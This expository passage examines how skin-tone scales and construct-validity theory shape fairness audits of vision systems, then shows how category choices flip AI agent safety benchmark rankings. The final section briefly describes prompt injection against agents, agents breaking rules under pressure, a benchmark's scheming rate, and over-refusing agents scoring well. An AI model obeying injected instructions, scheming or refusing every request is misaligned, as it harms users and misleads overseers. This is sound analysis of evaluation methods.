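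The generator might also have changed more than the skin. If redder faces smiled more often in the examples it learned from, making a face redder could also have lifted the corners of the mouth a little. Detecting a smile would then be correct, but the experiment would count it as an error. Thong and colleagues acknowledge that their edits sometimes alter other things, such as the background or the direction of the eyes. Comparing edited portraits with rebuilt ones removes errors made in rebuilding, but not in editing. Asking people whether the edited faces are smiling would be an easy check.

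Hue mattered much less for gender classification. In all four systems tested, lighter skin lowered accuracy on men by 3 to 6 points because the systems misclassified more of them as women. Changes in hue shifted accuracy on men by less than 1.5 points. An auditor who finds that hue makes little difference on one task therefore can't assume the same for other tasks.

The earlier recolouring experiment at IBM could not have found an effect of hue, because Muthukumar and colleagues changed only the brightness of the skin. They did so because the colour values in their well-lit portraits hardly differed between lighter- and darker-skinned people. Their conclusion that skin type does not drive the gender gap therefore applies only to brightness.

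### Contrast between a lesion and the skin

A light-to-dark scale can also leave out how a person's skin compares with what the software is meant to find. Paxton and colleagues used two public collections of pictures to measure this in their study of lesion-outlining software.

Their measure keeps the ITA of every pixel instead of averaging. For each picture, it compares the distribution of ITA values in the healthy skin with the distribution in the lesion, using the Wasserstein distance. Apart from a sign for direction, this is

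$$W = \int \left| F_S(x) - F_L(x) \right| dx$$

where $F_S(x)$ and $F_L(x)$ are the shares of skin and lesion pixels with an ITA of $x$ or less. $W$ is the average number of degrees by which the skin pixels would have to move to match the lesion pixels.

Suppose every skin pixel has an ITA of 40°, while half of the lesion's pixels are at 20° and half at 60°. Both averages are 40°, so comparing them shows no contrast. $W$ is 20°, because every lesion pixel has to move by 20° to match the skin.

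This measure of contrast, $W$, correlated with pixel accuracy far more strongly than skin tone did. In melanomas alone, the correlation was 0.67 or 0.68 in all three networks. Paxton and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on faint lesions and that auditors learn more from contrast than from skin-tone categories.

#### The size of the lesion

Some of this correlation may be due to the size of the lesion. Paxton and colleagues also measured the distance from the whole picture to the skin and from the whole picture to the lesion. The whole picture is a mixture of skin and lesion, so if the lesion covers a share $f$ of it, these distances are $fW$ and $(1-f)W$, where $W$ is the distance between the skin and the lesion.

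Pixel accuracy correlated with $(1-f)W$ at 0.68 to 0.69 and with $fW$ at −0.57 to −0.59. If contrast were all that mattered, both correlations should be positive. The negative correlation suggests that large lesions lower pixel accuracy, probably because they have longer edges to get wrong. If large lesions also tend to be fainter, some of the effect attributed to contrast is due to size.

Pixel accuracy is a poor measure of how well software outlines a lesion. If a lesion covers 5% of a picture, software that finds nothing still labels 95% of the pixels correctly. It would score zero on measures based on the overlap between its outline and the true one. Contrast correlated much more weakly with those overlap scores than with pixel accuracy.

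#### Too little dark skin to compare

The sample's narrow range of skin tones is a simpler explanation than contrast for the weak skin tone result. Most of the patients were Fitzpatrick types I and II, and a narrow range in one variable usually weakens its correlation with others. If skin tone and accuracy had a correlation of 0.5 in the general population, and the sample had a third of the population's spread in skin tone, the expected correlation would be about 0.19. Contrast varied much more in these pictures, so it was more likely to show a strong correlation with accuracy.

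An earlier study led by Marin Benčević, online as *Paper test* (marinbenc, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion about skin tone. Benčević's team trained a common type of segmentation network on two collections of pictures at a time and tested it on a third. Across 1,758 pictures, the average overlap score was 0.75 for the 23 that a computer scientist had labelled by eye as dark-skinned and 0.84 for the rest (one-sided p = 0.02). When the network was trained on pictures from the same collections it was tested on, the scores were 0.84 and 0.90, and the difference was not significant.

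The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. In the marinbenc study, lighter skin by ITA correlated with the overlap score at 0.28. Paxton and colleagues found that contrast correlated with the same score at 0.24 to 0.30. The studies used different collections and neither measured skin with a meter, but skin tone correlated with the score about as strongly in one study as contrast did in the other.

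### Does contrast explain the gap or explain it away?

According to the marinbenc study, part of the gap comes from contrast, because most lesions stand out less on dark skin and are therefore harder to outline. If this is right, contrast is a mediator, a step by which skin tone affects the errors, and adjusting for it would hide that part of the gap without helping any patient.

Suppose software fails to outline 30% of faint lesions and 5% of clear ones, whatever the patient's skin tone. Lesions are faint in 60% of dark-skinned patients and 20% of light-skinned ones.

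| | Faint lesions | Clear lesions | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, dark skin | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Failure rate, light skin | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Gap | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points |

An auditor who compares only lesions of equal contrast finds no gap and correctly concludes that the software treats equally visible lesions alike. But the software still fails twice as many dark-skinned patients as light-skinned ones, and knowing that faint edges are the cause doesn't help the patients it fails.

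The contrast could also differ for reasons unrelated to skin. If most of the dark-skinned patients in a collection came from one clinic with a poor camera, the camera would make their lesions look faint. The clinic would then be a confounder, because it would affect both who is in the group and how often the software fails. Adjusting for contrast would remove most of the clinic's influence, and a better camera would remove the gap. In real collections, both explanations can be partly true.

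Artificially fading the edges of lesions, as suggested earlier, would show whether low contrast causes errors, but not whether dark skin causes low contrast. To test that, a researcher could place the same simulated lesion on lighter and darker skin, or photograph patients of different skin tones with the same camera and lighting.

ITA is a bad unit for that second test because it compresses differences at the dark end. With b* fixed at 15, a lesion with L* = 50 on skin with L* = 70 has a contrast of 53°. A lesion with L* = 20 on skin with L* = 40 has a contrast of 30°, although the difference in lightness is the same. A study that measures contrast in degrees of ITA could therefore find lower contrast on dark skin partly because of the formula. Measuring contrast as a difference in L*, or as a full colour difference, would avoid this.

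Muthukumar and colleagues had a similar problem with hair. Of the 33 darker-skinned women whom IBM's classifier misclassified, 29 had short hair, and short hair was more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than among the lighter-skinned ones (46%). Hair length could have produced much of the accuracy gap between the two groups, but a gap remained when the team compared women with the same hair length. Among short-haired women, the classifier was right on 75% of darker-skinned women and 90% of lighter-skinned ones. Among long-haired women, it was right on 92% and 99.5%. The team then cropped out the hair and trained new classifiers on the faces alone. One of them was right on 66% of darker-skinned women and 81% of lighter-skinned ones. This shows that a gap can arise without hair, but not how much IBM's original product relied on hair.

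A sensible audit of lesion software reports the raw gap between skin tones first, then breaks it down by contrast so that developers know what to fix. Reporting contrast alone would not show whom the failures affect. The usual remedy may not be enough. The marinbenc study gave darker skin more weight in training and used a different colour space, but the gap in overlap on unfamiliar collections stayed at 0.09.

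### When skin tone is the outcome

An audit of an image generator measures skin tone as its result, rather than using it to sort people before comparing errors. The auditor asks for "a person" many times and records the skin tones of the people who appear, so the finding omits anything the scale leaves out.

Thong and colleagues examined 10,000 images from each of two existing generators trained on FFHQ. Red skin made up 82% of the training faces, and 82% and 83% of the faces from the two generators. An audit that measured only lightness would have classed about a third of the generated faces as dark and missed the shortage of yellow skin.

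#### Two commercial generators on three scales

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each with "photorealistic" added. Each model produced 400 images per prompt, or 3,200 in total. Software classed 96% of the faces as White. It also classed 94% of the people in Gemini's images as women and 71% of those in GPT's images as men.

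To measure skin, Balestrio first corrected the colours of each image, treating the brightest part of the background as white. Software then masked the eyes, lips and eyebrows, found the dominant skin colours and matched their average to the nearest swatch on three scales. These were Monk, a colour version of Fitzpatrick, and PERLA, an 11-colour palette on which higher numbers are lighter. For "a person", the results were:

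| Measure | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| Average Monk tone | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| Spread of Monk tones (standard deviation) | 1.48 | 0.61 |
| Average PERLA tone | 8.90 | 7.82 |
| Spread of PERLA tones (standard deviation) | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Share in Fitzpatrick types I and II | 94% | 28% |

The people in Gemini's images had darker skin than those in GPT's on all three scales, but which model's skin tones were more varied depended on the scale. For the same images, GPT's skin tones were more than twice as spread out as Gemini's on the Monk scale but less spread out on PERLA.

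The uneven spacing of the Monk swatches probably explains this. The first four differ by only about 7 units of lightness, so pale faces that differ only slightly can receive several different tones. Tone 5 is the nearest swatch for most skin with a lightness between about 67 and 83, so much larger differences among Gemini's faces would fall within one tone. An auditor who used only the Monk scale could report that GPT was the more diverse model because of small differences between pale faces.

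Women's faces also matched darker swatches than men's. Balestrio suggests that makeup contributes, because the models often gave women blush and warm-toned cheeks, and the matching procedure doesn't record redness separately. By straight-line colour distance, though, a face that exactly matches Monk's fourth swatch would need about 22 more units of redness (a*) before the fifth became a better match. Blush on the cheeks is unlikely to shift a face's average colour that far. Yellower or darker shading would have more effect, so makeup explains at most part of the difference.

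Balestrio wanted to separate pigmentation from lighting, but a generated person has no pigmentation, so the colour correction can only estimate what skin colour a viewer would think the person has. This estimate may be wrong when the background contains nothing white, because correcting a beige wall to white shifts the skin towards blue.

#### Measuring colour without a scale

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, gave three other generators 150 prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore", that each named an occupation, a place or a surname. They collected 100 images for each. An AI model assigned a race to every face, and the team compared the results with US census figures. They also recorded lightness and hue angle without using swatches, and measured variety with ΔE2000, a refined version of the colour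 difference formula.

The main score for race is the total variation distance, which is the share of a prompt's images that would have to show a person of a different race for the results to match the census. It averaged 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Stable Diffusion was the worst by this score, but it also produced the darkest and most varied skin tones.

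The difference was large even among faces classed as Black. Their average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. A count by race would treat all these faces as equivalent, and so would a light/dark split at 60. (Some of the difference could be exposure, since Mucher and colleagues averaged the skin pixels without correcting for light. Imagen's figure also rests on only 172 faces out of 15,000.)

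Colour difference measures how far apart two colours are but not in which direction, so a set of faces that runs from light to dark can score the same as one that runs from red to yellow. Mucher and colleagues plotted the hue angles but did not report a balance between red and yellow, reasoning that policymakers may not yet care about undertones.

Suppose one generator gives everybody skin with L* = 70, a* = 16 and b* = 14, and another gives everybody L* = 70, a* = 8 and b* = 20. Both skin colours have the same lightness and are closest to Monk's fifth swatch, and the colour difference within each generator's output is zero. Only the hue angles, 41° for the first and 68° for the second, show that the first generator draws nobody with yellowish skin and the second draws nobody with reddish skin.

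## What construct validity theory asks of a category scheme

Every scheme for classifying skin leaves something out, but this is a fault only if the scheme omits part of what the auditor wants to measure. A scale that ignores redness may work well in a study of melanin but badly in a test of smile detectors. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s because they can't check a test of anxiety or intelligence by observing the trait directly. Their theory of construct validity concerns the evidence that can support interpreting a score as a measure of something unobservable.

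### A network of expected relations

From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should check before publishing a test. Its report introduced the term "construct validity", which two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They contrast it with the simpler case in which the tester has a criterion, an outcome that settles whether the test works. An employer, for example, can compare applicants' test scores with how well they later do the job.

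Many constructs have no good criterion to check a measure against. A psychiatrist may rate a patient "compulsively rigid" after seeing him straighten a desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence than a test score. Similarly, when researchers check a skin-type formula against a dermatologist's labels, the labels may be hardly better evidence of skin type than the formula's results.

Cronbach and Meehl therefore look at many relations at once. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career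 aims. Of the two, only anxiety would explain this pattern.

Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of expected relations a nomological network. It links the construct to other constructs and to observable things. If an instrument records skin pigmentation, its readings should get darker as melanin increases, stay the same when the room lighting changes, and not depend on which race an onlooker thinks the person is. ITA from a meter tracks melanin well, but ITA from photographs is sensitive to lighting. Cronbach and Meehl warn that if a passing influence swings scores over a wide range, the scores are a poor guide to what is typical of the person.

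Validity in this sense is a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl estimate it by squaring correlations, which gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Howard and colleagues found that lightness in photographs correlated with meter readings at 0.45 under loosely controlled conditions, and at 0.92 with a single camera and a grey background. The shared variation is about 20% in the first case and 85% in the second. The validity of "lightness from pixels" therefore depends on how the photographs were taken.

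A measure can also agree too closely with something it isn't meant to measure. An item on an intelligence test that correlated at 0.95 with age would be suspect, because the scores of children of different ages ought to overlap. In the photograph experiment by Cook and colleagues, average Monk ratings completely separated the pictures of White people from those of Black people. That would be a good result for a measure of race, but it is a warning for a measure of pigmentation, because two of the Black people had skin that measured about the same as that of two of the White people.

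When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the instrument, in the measure it is compared with, or in the theory. The two mismatched colour meters are an example.

The standard of comparison can also change. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly agreed with the sense of touch. Thermometers then proved more regular than touch, and people now trust them over it. Colour meters have only partly replaced human judgement in this way. Researchers already use them to correct human raters, but cannot use them to settle absolute values while two makes of meter disagree so much.

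This works only among people who accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. Similarly, Cook and colleagues treat the influence of perceived race on Monk ratings as an error, but Schumann and colleagues could count it as partial support.

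Psychologists cite this theory more often than they apply it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers test these networks in the way Cronbach and Meehl advised, and that nobody therefore knows how valid many popular measures are.

### Agreement between different methods

Two measures may agree because they capture the same construct, or only because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, give an example in which schoolchildren rated each other. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children were probably reporting their general impression of each classmate.

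Researchers therefore need both convergent evidence, which is agreement between different methods of measuring one construct, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of agreement between measures of different constructs. To collect both, they measure at least two constructs by at least two methods and correlate every measure with every other.

Suppose the constructs are how light a person's skin is and how easily it burns. A questionnaire asks people about both. A colour meter then measures lightness, and a lamp test finds how small a dose of ultraviolet light reddens the skin. These correlations are invented, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each measure with a repeat of itself:

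| | Lightness, questionnaire | Burning, questionnaire | Lightness, meter | Burning, lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Burning, questionnaire | 0.75 | (0.80) | | |
| Lightness, meter | 0.60 | 0.50 | (0.98) | |
| Burning, lamp | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Two measures of the same construct should correlate well above zero. Both pairs do, at 0.60 for lightness and 0.45 for burning.
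- That correlation should be higher than those between measures that differ in both construct and method, which are 0.35 and 0.50 here. Lightness passes. Burning fails, because people's answers about burning agree better with the colour meter than with the lamp test.
- A measure should agree more with another measure of its own construct than with a different construct measured by its own method. Both questionnaire measures fail, because they correlate with each other at 0.75. Both physical measures pass.
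- The constructs should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method. Checking this takes at least three constructs.

Light skin and easy burning correlate at 0.75 in the questionnaire but at 0.40 in the physical tests, so a researcher with only the questionnaire would overestimate how closely they are related. Much of the apparent link comes from the questionnaire itself, perhaps because people infer how easily they burn from the skin colour they think they have.

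Photograph ratings carry the same risk. An annotator who assigns a Monk skin tone and a race from one picture bases both on a single impression, so the two labels will correlate more strongly than pigmentation and race do.

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between the most similar methods and validity as agreement between the most different ones, with a continuum between them. Two meters that shine white light on the same forehead are near the similar end, so their correlation of 0.98 on lightness is mostly evidence of reliability. A comparison with melanin in a skin sample is much better evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske's matrix consists of correlations, so it cannot reveal a constant offset, and the two meters could pass every requirement even if one always read higher than the other by the same amount.

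### Validity as a judgement about use

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, widened the theory to cover what people do with scores. In *Validity* (1987), he argued that construct validity is the only type of validity and that it draws on many kinds of evidence. In his best-known definition, published in 1989 and restated in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), validity is an "overall evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. It is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself, so one conclusion drawn from a test can be sound while another is not.

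Messick names two main threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, in which a measure leaves out part of the construct. The first Fitzpatrick scale has this problem if someone uses it for human skin in general, because all four of its types were for White people. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something outside the construct affects the scores. In a history exam with difficult wording, poor readers get lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. Similarly, shadows in a photograph distort the ITA values that software calculates from it.

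Whether a factor is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American teachers' standards include it in a broader construct called "mathematical power". Similarly, perceived race contaminates a Monk skin tone rating meant to record pigment but belongs in one meant to record how others see a person.

Messick also separated the interpretation of a score from its use, and the evidence for each from its consequences. These distinctions raise four questions about the ITA limit of −50° that the FDA proposed for pulse oximeter tests. Do ITA values reflect melanin? Does the limit identify patients on whom oximeters tend to fail, at a reasonable cost? What values does a label such as "very dark" imply, and whose skin is the reference point? What happens to patients and manufacturers if regulators adopt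 the limit?

The four questions overlap, as Messick admitted. The education researcher Lorrie Shepard (2016) calls his four-way scheme a mistake because it led people to treat connected aspects of validity as separate. She still thinks researchers should validate a test for particular uses. The American professional standards for testing also refer to "proposed uses". Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, notes that no definition of validity satisfies everyone in the debate.

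### Validity as cause and effect

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejects most of this expansion. It defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. The definition does not include social consequences or correlations with other measures.

The difference matters whenever two attributes are correlated. Meter readings for Black and White volunteers in Maryland barely overlapped, so in that sample ITA would predict quite well which race an onlooker saw. But if onlookers changed their minds about someone's race, the meter reading would stay the same, so by the causal definition ITA does not measure perceived race, even when the two are strongly correlated.

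Monk ratings from photographs respond to both perceived race and pigment, so by the same definition they seem to measure both. In the earlier *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh describe a stricter model, in which scores depend on only one underlying attribute. Under that model, a measure is biased if people with the same level of the attribute get different scores depending on their group. Cook and colleagues found this kind of bias in Monk ratings of Black and White people with the same measured lightness.

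Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study how the attribute produces the score. For a colour meter, this means tracing the light from the lamp to the skin and back to the sensor, then how the formula turns the sensor's reading into a score. For a Monk rating, it means finding out how a person looking at a photograph chooses a swatch. Experiments that change only the lighting, or only the apparent race of a face, are more useful for this than more correlations.

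### From psychology to fairness audits

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to research on algorithmic fairness, drawing on psychology, education and political science. They argue that many of the harms in this field come from a mismatch between a construct and how it is measured. In the British benefits system, for example, a claimant earning £1,000 a month might get paid on 30 March and again on 29 April. The system measured income over a fixed one-month window, so it could count both payments, record £2,000 and refuse support.

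In other cases the construct is harder to define. COMPAS, a risk score for American courts, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do, so this definition can make heavily policed people look more dangerous than they are.

Jacobs and Wallach apply the same reasoning to fairness. Researchers who argue over which fairness formula is right often disagree about what fairness means, which is a dispute about values. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats social categories as unobservable constructs too. An audit can therefore go wrong in measuring either the error rate or the group.

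#### Four levels

The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier proposed a way to locate such mismatches in 2001. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted it for evaluations of generative AI. They distinguish the background concept (everything people mean by a term), the systematised concept (one explicit definition), the instrument and the measurements. Two audits of "skin tone" might fill in the levels like this:

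| Level | Audit of a camera system | Audit of how people are treated |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Skin tone, in every sense | Skin tone, in every sense |
| Systematised concept | Amount of melanin in the skin | How dark ordinary onlookers think a person is |
| Instrument | Colour meter, ITA formula and six bands | Photographs, Monk swatches and ten annotators |
| Measurements | 33.7°, "intermediate" | Median tone of 6 |

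The levels separate conceptual questions from operational ones. Communities affected by the audit can join the debate on a conceptual question, such as whether perceived race belongs in a skin-tone label, without knowing any statistics. A laboratory is needed for operational questions, such as whether the Delfin or the Nix measures melanin correctly.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), a shorter version of the same argument, says that people in machine learning tend to skip the second level and go straight from the background concept to the instrument. An auditor does this by writing only "we measured skin tone with the Monk scale". The same gap appears in tests of language models. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, point out that an engineer and a cognitive scientist may want to know different things about a model's "mathematical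 ability".

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity evidence, including convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence. They also say researchers must recheck validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

### Three scales for three purposes

The next table applies the four tests to three purposes. It assumes people report their own Fitzpatrick type, annotators assign Monk tones from photographs, and a researcher measures ITA with a meter on bare skin. The last column is a judgement in Messick's sense, so it also accounts for the consequences of a wrong label.

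| Purpose and scale | Expected relation | What else affects the score | Does the construct cause the score? | Verdict for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicting sunburn** | | | | |
| Fitzpatrick | Lower types burn more | Memory; beliefs about one's own skin | Yes, through remembered burns | Best starting point; a wrong answer can mean a burn |
| Monk | Lighter tones burn more | Lighting; perceived race | No, pigment affects both | Weak and risky |
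| ITA | Higher angles burn more | Recent tan; make of meter | No, pigment affects both | Possible supplement |
| **Checking how a camera system handles pigment** | | | | |
| Fitzpatrick | Higher types have more melanin | Sun reaction; memory | Only loosely | Poor; can hide a gap |
| Monk | Darker tones have more melanin | Perceived race; lighting | Yes, along with other causes | Rough check only |
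| ITA | Lower angles have more melanin | Make of meter; yellowness | Yes | Best, with one checked meter |
| **Detecting treatment that follows perceived race** | | | | |
| Fitzpatrick | Types match the race onlookers see | Sun reaction; memory | Hardly | Poor; can clear an unfair system |
| Monk | Tones match the race onlookers see | Pigment; lighting | Partly | Closest of the three, but incomplete |
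| ITA | Angles match the race onlookers see | Pigment differences within each race | No | Poor; can clear an unfair system |

Predicting sunburn is the easiest purpose to check because a researcher can shine a small dose of ultraviolet light on a patch of skin and see whether it reddens. The Fitzpatrick questions have an advantage because they ask about burning, and their poor match with skin colour does not matter for this purpose. If ITA turned out to predict burns better than the questions do, a doctor should use ITA to set the lamp, whether or not sensitivity to the sun causes the ITA reading.

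ITA from a meter is the best of the three for auditing how a camera system handles pigment. But an auditor may instead want to know, as Thong and colleagues do, how a model handles the colours that reach it. The construct is then apparent colour, and ITA from the pixels is a suitable instrument. Shadows make it a poor measure of pigment, but they are part of the apparent colour it should record.

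Treatment that follows perceived race is the hardest of the three. Suppose security software flags 20% of the people onlookers see as Black and 10% of everyone else, with 500 people in each group. An auditor ignores race and divides the 1,000 people into a darker and a lighter half, using a meter that measures skin colour perfectly. The darker half contains 350 of the people seen as Black and 150 of the others.

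| | Seen as Black | Seen as another race | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker half | 350 | 150 | 70 + 15 = 85 | 17% |
| Lighter half | 150 | 350 | 30 + 35 = 65 | 13% |

The auditor finds a gap of 4 points, but the gap by perceived race is 10 points. The auditor has measured the wrong thing, even though every meter reading is correct.

Monk ratings would probably come closer to measuring perceived race, because the race that annotators see influences how they rate skin tone. They would still miss what onlookers infer from hair, facial features or clothing. Asking several onlookers which race they see would be simpler. Monk ratings are more useful when the suspected discrimination is colourism, in which people treat those with darker-looking skin worse, even within one race.

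None of the three scales is best for every purpose, so an auditor cannot defend one simply by calling it "validated". Defending a scale by the size of the gap it produces would be circular.

### Does a harmful effect make a measure invalid?

Suppose a landlord holds an accurate colour meter to each applicant's wrist and rejects everyone with an ITA below 10°. Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the meter is still a valid measure of pigmentation, and whether the landlord's use of it is moral or legal is a separate question.

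Messick counts harm against a measure's validity only when it comes from a fault in the measurement. He treats harm that follows from an accurate description of people as a problem of social policy. The landlord's meter has no measurement fault, so on his account the harm it does would not make it invalid.

Suppose a manufacturer uses a skin-color meter to recruit "very dark" volunteers for an oximeter test, and the meter reads everyone 36 degrees too dark. The oximeter goes on sale after hardly any testing on the darkest skin, and patients are harmed. For Messick, this harm is evidence of invalidity because it comes from a measurement error. Under the causal definition, oddly, the meter is still valid because more pigment causes a lower reading, so a critic has to describe the offset in other terms, such as poor calibration.

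In the security software example, the two views lead to the same conclusion. If the company says that its small gap in ITA proves it does not discriminate by race, Messick would reject that interpretation of the scores. Borsboom and colleagues would say that ITA is a valid measure of pigment but not of perceived race.

So the two sides disagree less about particular cases than about how much the word "valid" should cover. The narrow definition has a practical advantage because a laboratory can find out whether pigment drives a meter's readings without predicting how buyers will use it, and the answer does not change if a dermatologist sells the meter to a landlord. Messick himself once drew a similar line in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), where he wrote that scientific evidence can show whether a test is an adequate measure, but deciding whether to use it requires an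 ethical judgement about the likely consequences.

The broad definition of validity suits audits because they always put their categories to some use. A regulator who reads that a scale is "valid" will probably take this as approval for the purpose at hand. Consequences can also expose a fault that correlations missed. If oximeters keep failing on patients whom the test was supposed to represent, that is a reason to check the meter.

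Borsboom and colleagues had conceded part of Messick's case in their earlier paper. They asked whether IQ scores measure intelligence and found that it depends on the theory of measurement. The scores do not measure intelligence under one strict theory, because people with different patterns of answers can get the same score, but they do by definition under one reading of another theory. Neither logic nor evidence settles which theory to use, so Borsboom and colleagues concluded, "much to our surprise", that validity involves norms and values, as Messick had said. This concession covers only what counts as measurement, not whether anyone gets hurt.

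For an audit, the more useful position is that harm alone does not make a measure invalid, but is a good reason to look for a fault. If the auditor finds a shadow, an offset or a missing group, they should correct the measure or stop using it for that purpose. If they find no fault, they should report that the readings are accurate and object to how the measure is being used.

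## How category choices change AI safety results

Safety tests of language models also group their cases, but usually by kind of harm or misbehaviour, such as weapons, fraud or privacy. A common way to get one overall score is to average the categories' failure rates, so the score depends on how many categories there are.

Suppose a test has 900 ordinary prompts and 100 that ask for help with weapons. Model X fails on 1% of the ordinary prompts and 31% of the weapons prompts. Model Y fails on 6% and 10%, respectively. The tester either treats the ordinary prompts as one category or splits them into nine equal categories, each with the same failure rate as the ordinary prompts overall.

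| Categories | Model X | Model Y | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (ordinary, weapons) | 16% | 8% | Y |
| Ten (nine ordinary, weapons) | 4% | 6.4% | X |

Both rows use the same prompts and answers. Splitting the ordinary prompts into more categories cuts the weight of the weapons category from a half to a tenth, and X leads whenever that weight is below about 19%. Y leads 6.8% to 7% with four ordinary categories, but X leads 6% to 6.7% with five.

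Counting every prompt equally would also give 4% and 6.4%. This method isn't neutral, because whoever wrote the test chose to include 100 weapons prompts rather than 500.

### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Published scores can flip in the same way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models as agents, systems that use tools such as email or a command line. The four benchmarks were fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. In AgentHarm, a user asks the agent to do something harmful. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. In ODCV-Bench, the agent is under pressure to hit a target and can do so by breaking rules.

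These are the failure rates for six of the models:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B looks safer than Claude Opus 4.6, at 24.8% against 29.5%. If the two injection tests count as one category, Claude looks safer, at 22.7% against 24.7%. (Li and colleagues do not average the scores themselves, because each benchmark measures something different.)

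Li and colleagues compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's W, the measure of agreement on order that Cu and colleagues used for skin-tone annotators. W was 0.10 for the eleven models with complete results. Four random rankings would have an average W of 0.25, so they found no sign that the benchmarks agree on which models are safer.

Some disagreement between the benchmarks is expected because they cover three different risks, and chance adds to it. On AgentHarm, for example, rates of 4% and 12% mean two and six failures in 50 tests. InjecAgent barely ranks the models because ten of the eleven scored zero.

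The two injection tests should agree, but they give opposite results for the three models at the top of the table. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% scores to these capable models following every instruction, including the attacker's. But the same models followed none of the attackers' instructions on InjecAgent.

A score read in the wrong direction would also produce this pattern. The team calculated AgentDojo's attack success rate as one minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction made the most resistant models look the most vulnerable. Undoing the subtraction would give all three models 0% on both injection tests and make Grok the worst of the eleven on every benchmark. Kendall's W, recalculated from the published scores with ties averaged, would rise from about 0.19 to about 0.56. The headline result depends on which explanation is right,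 and the scores alone are not enough to determine that.

Model rankings also differ between benchmarks other than AgentDojo. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the lower failure rates on AgentHarm but the second-highest on ODCV-Bench. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the worst on InjecAgent but the second-best on ODCV-Bench. A buyer who checked only one of these risks could easily pick a model that is weak on another.

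#### What 40 benchmarks cover

Li and colleagues also sorted 40 agent-safety benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, by ten kinds of risk and six design features. The features include where the pressure to misbehave comes from, how realistic the setting is and how the scoring works. In 24 of the 40, the score covers only safety, not usefulness, so an agent that refused every request could score very well.

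Nine benchmarks focus on risks from several agents interacting, but none focuses on robustness, such as whether an agent still behaves safely when someone rewords the request. An evaluation built from these benchmarks would leave out part of what it is meant to cover, as the original Fitzpatrick scale did.

A category can also look well covered when its benchmarks test only part of it. All six benchmarks dedicated to agents' memory test attacks on it. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises its own history to save space, which can happen without an attacker.

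Small details of a test can matter as much as its category. In one benchmark the survey covers, removing a single tool lowered the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

One author assigned the survey's risk categories, and three language models then reviewed them and suggested almost no changes. Li and colleagues warn that this agreement probably overstates how reliable the labels are, because the models could see the existing ones.

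### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

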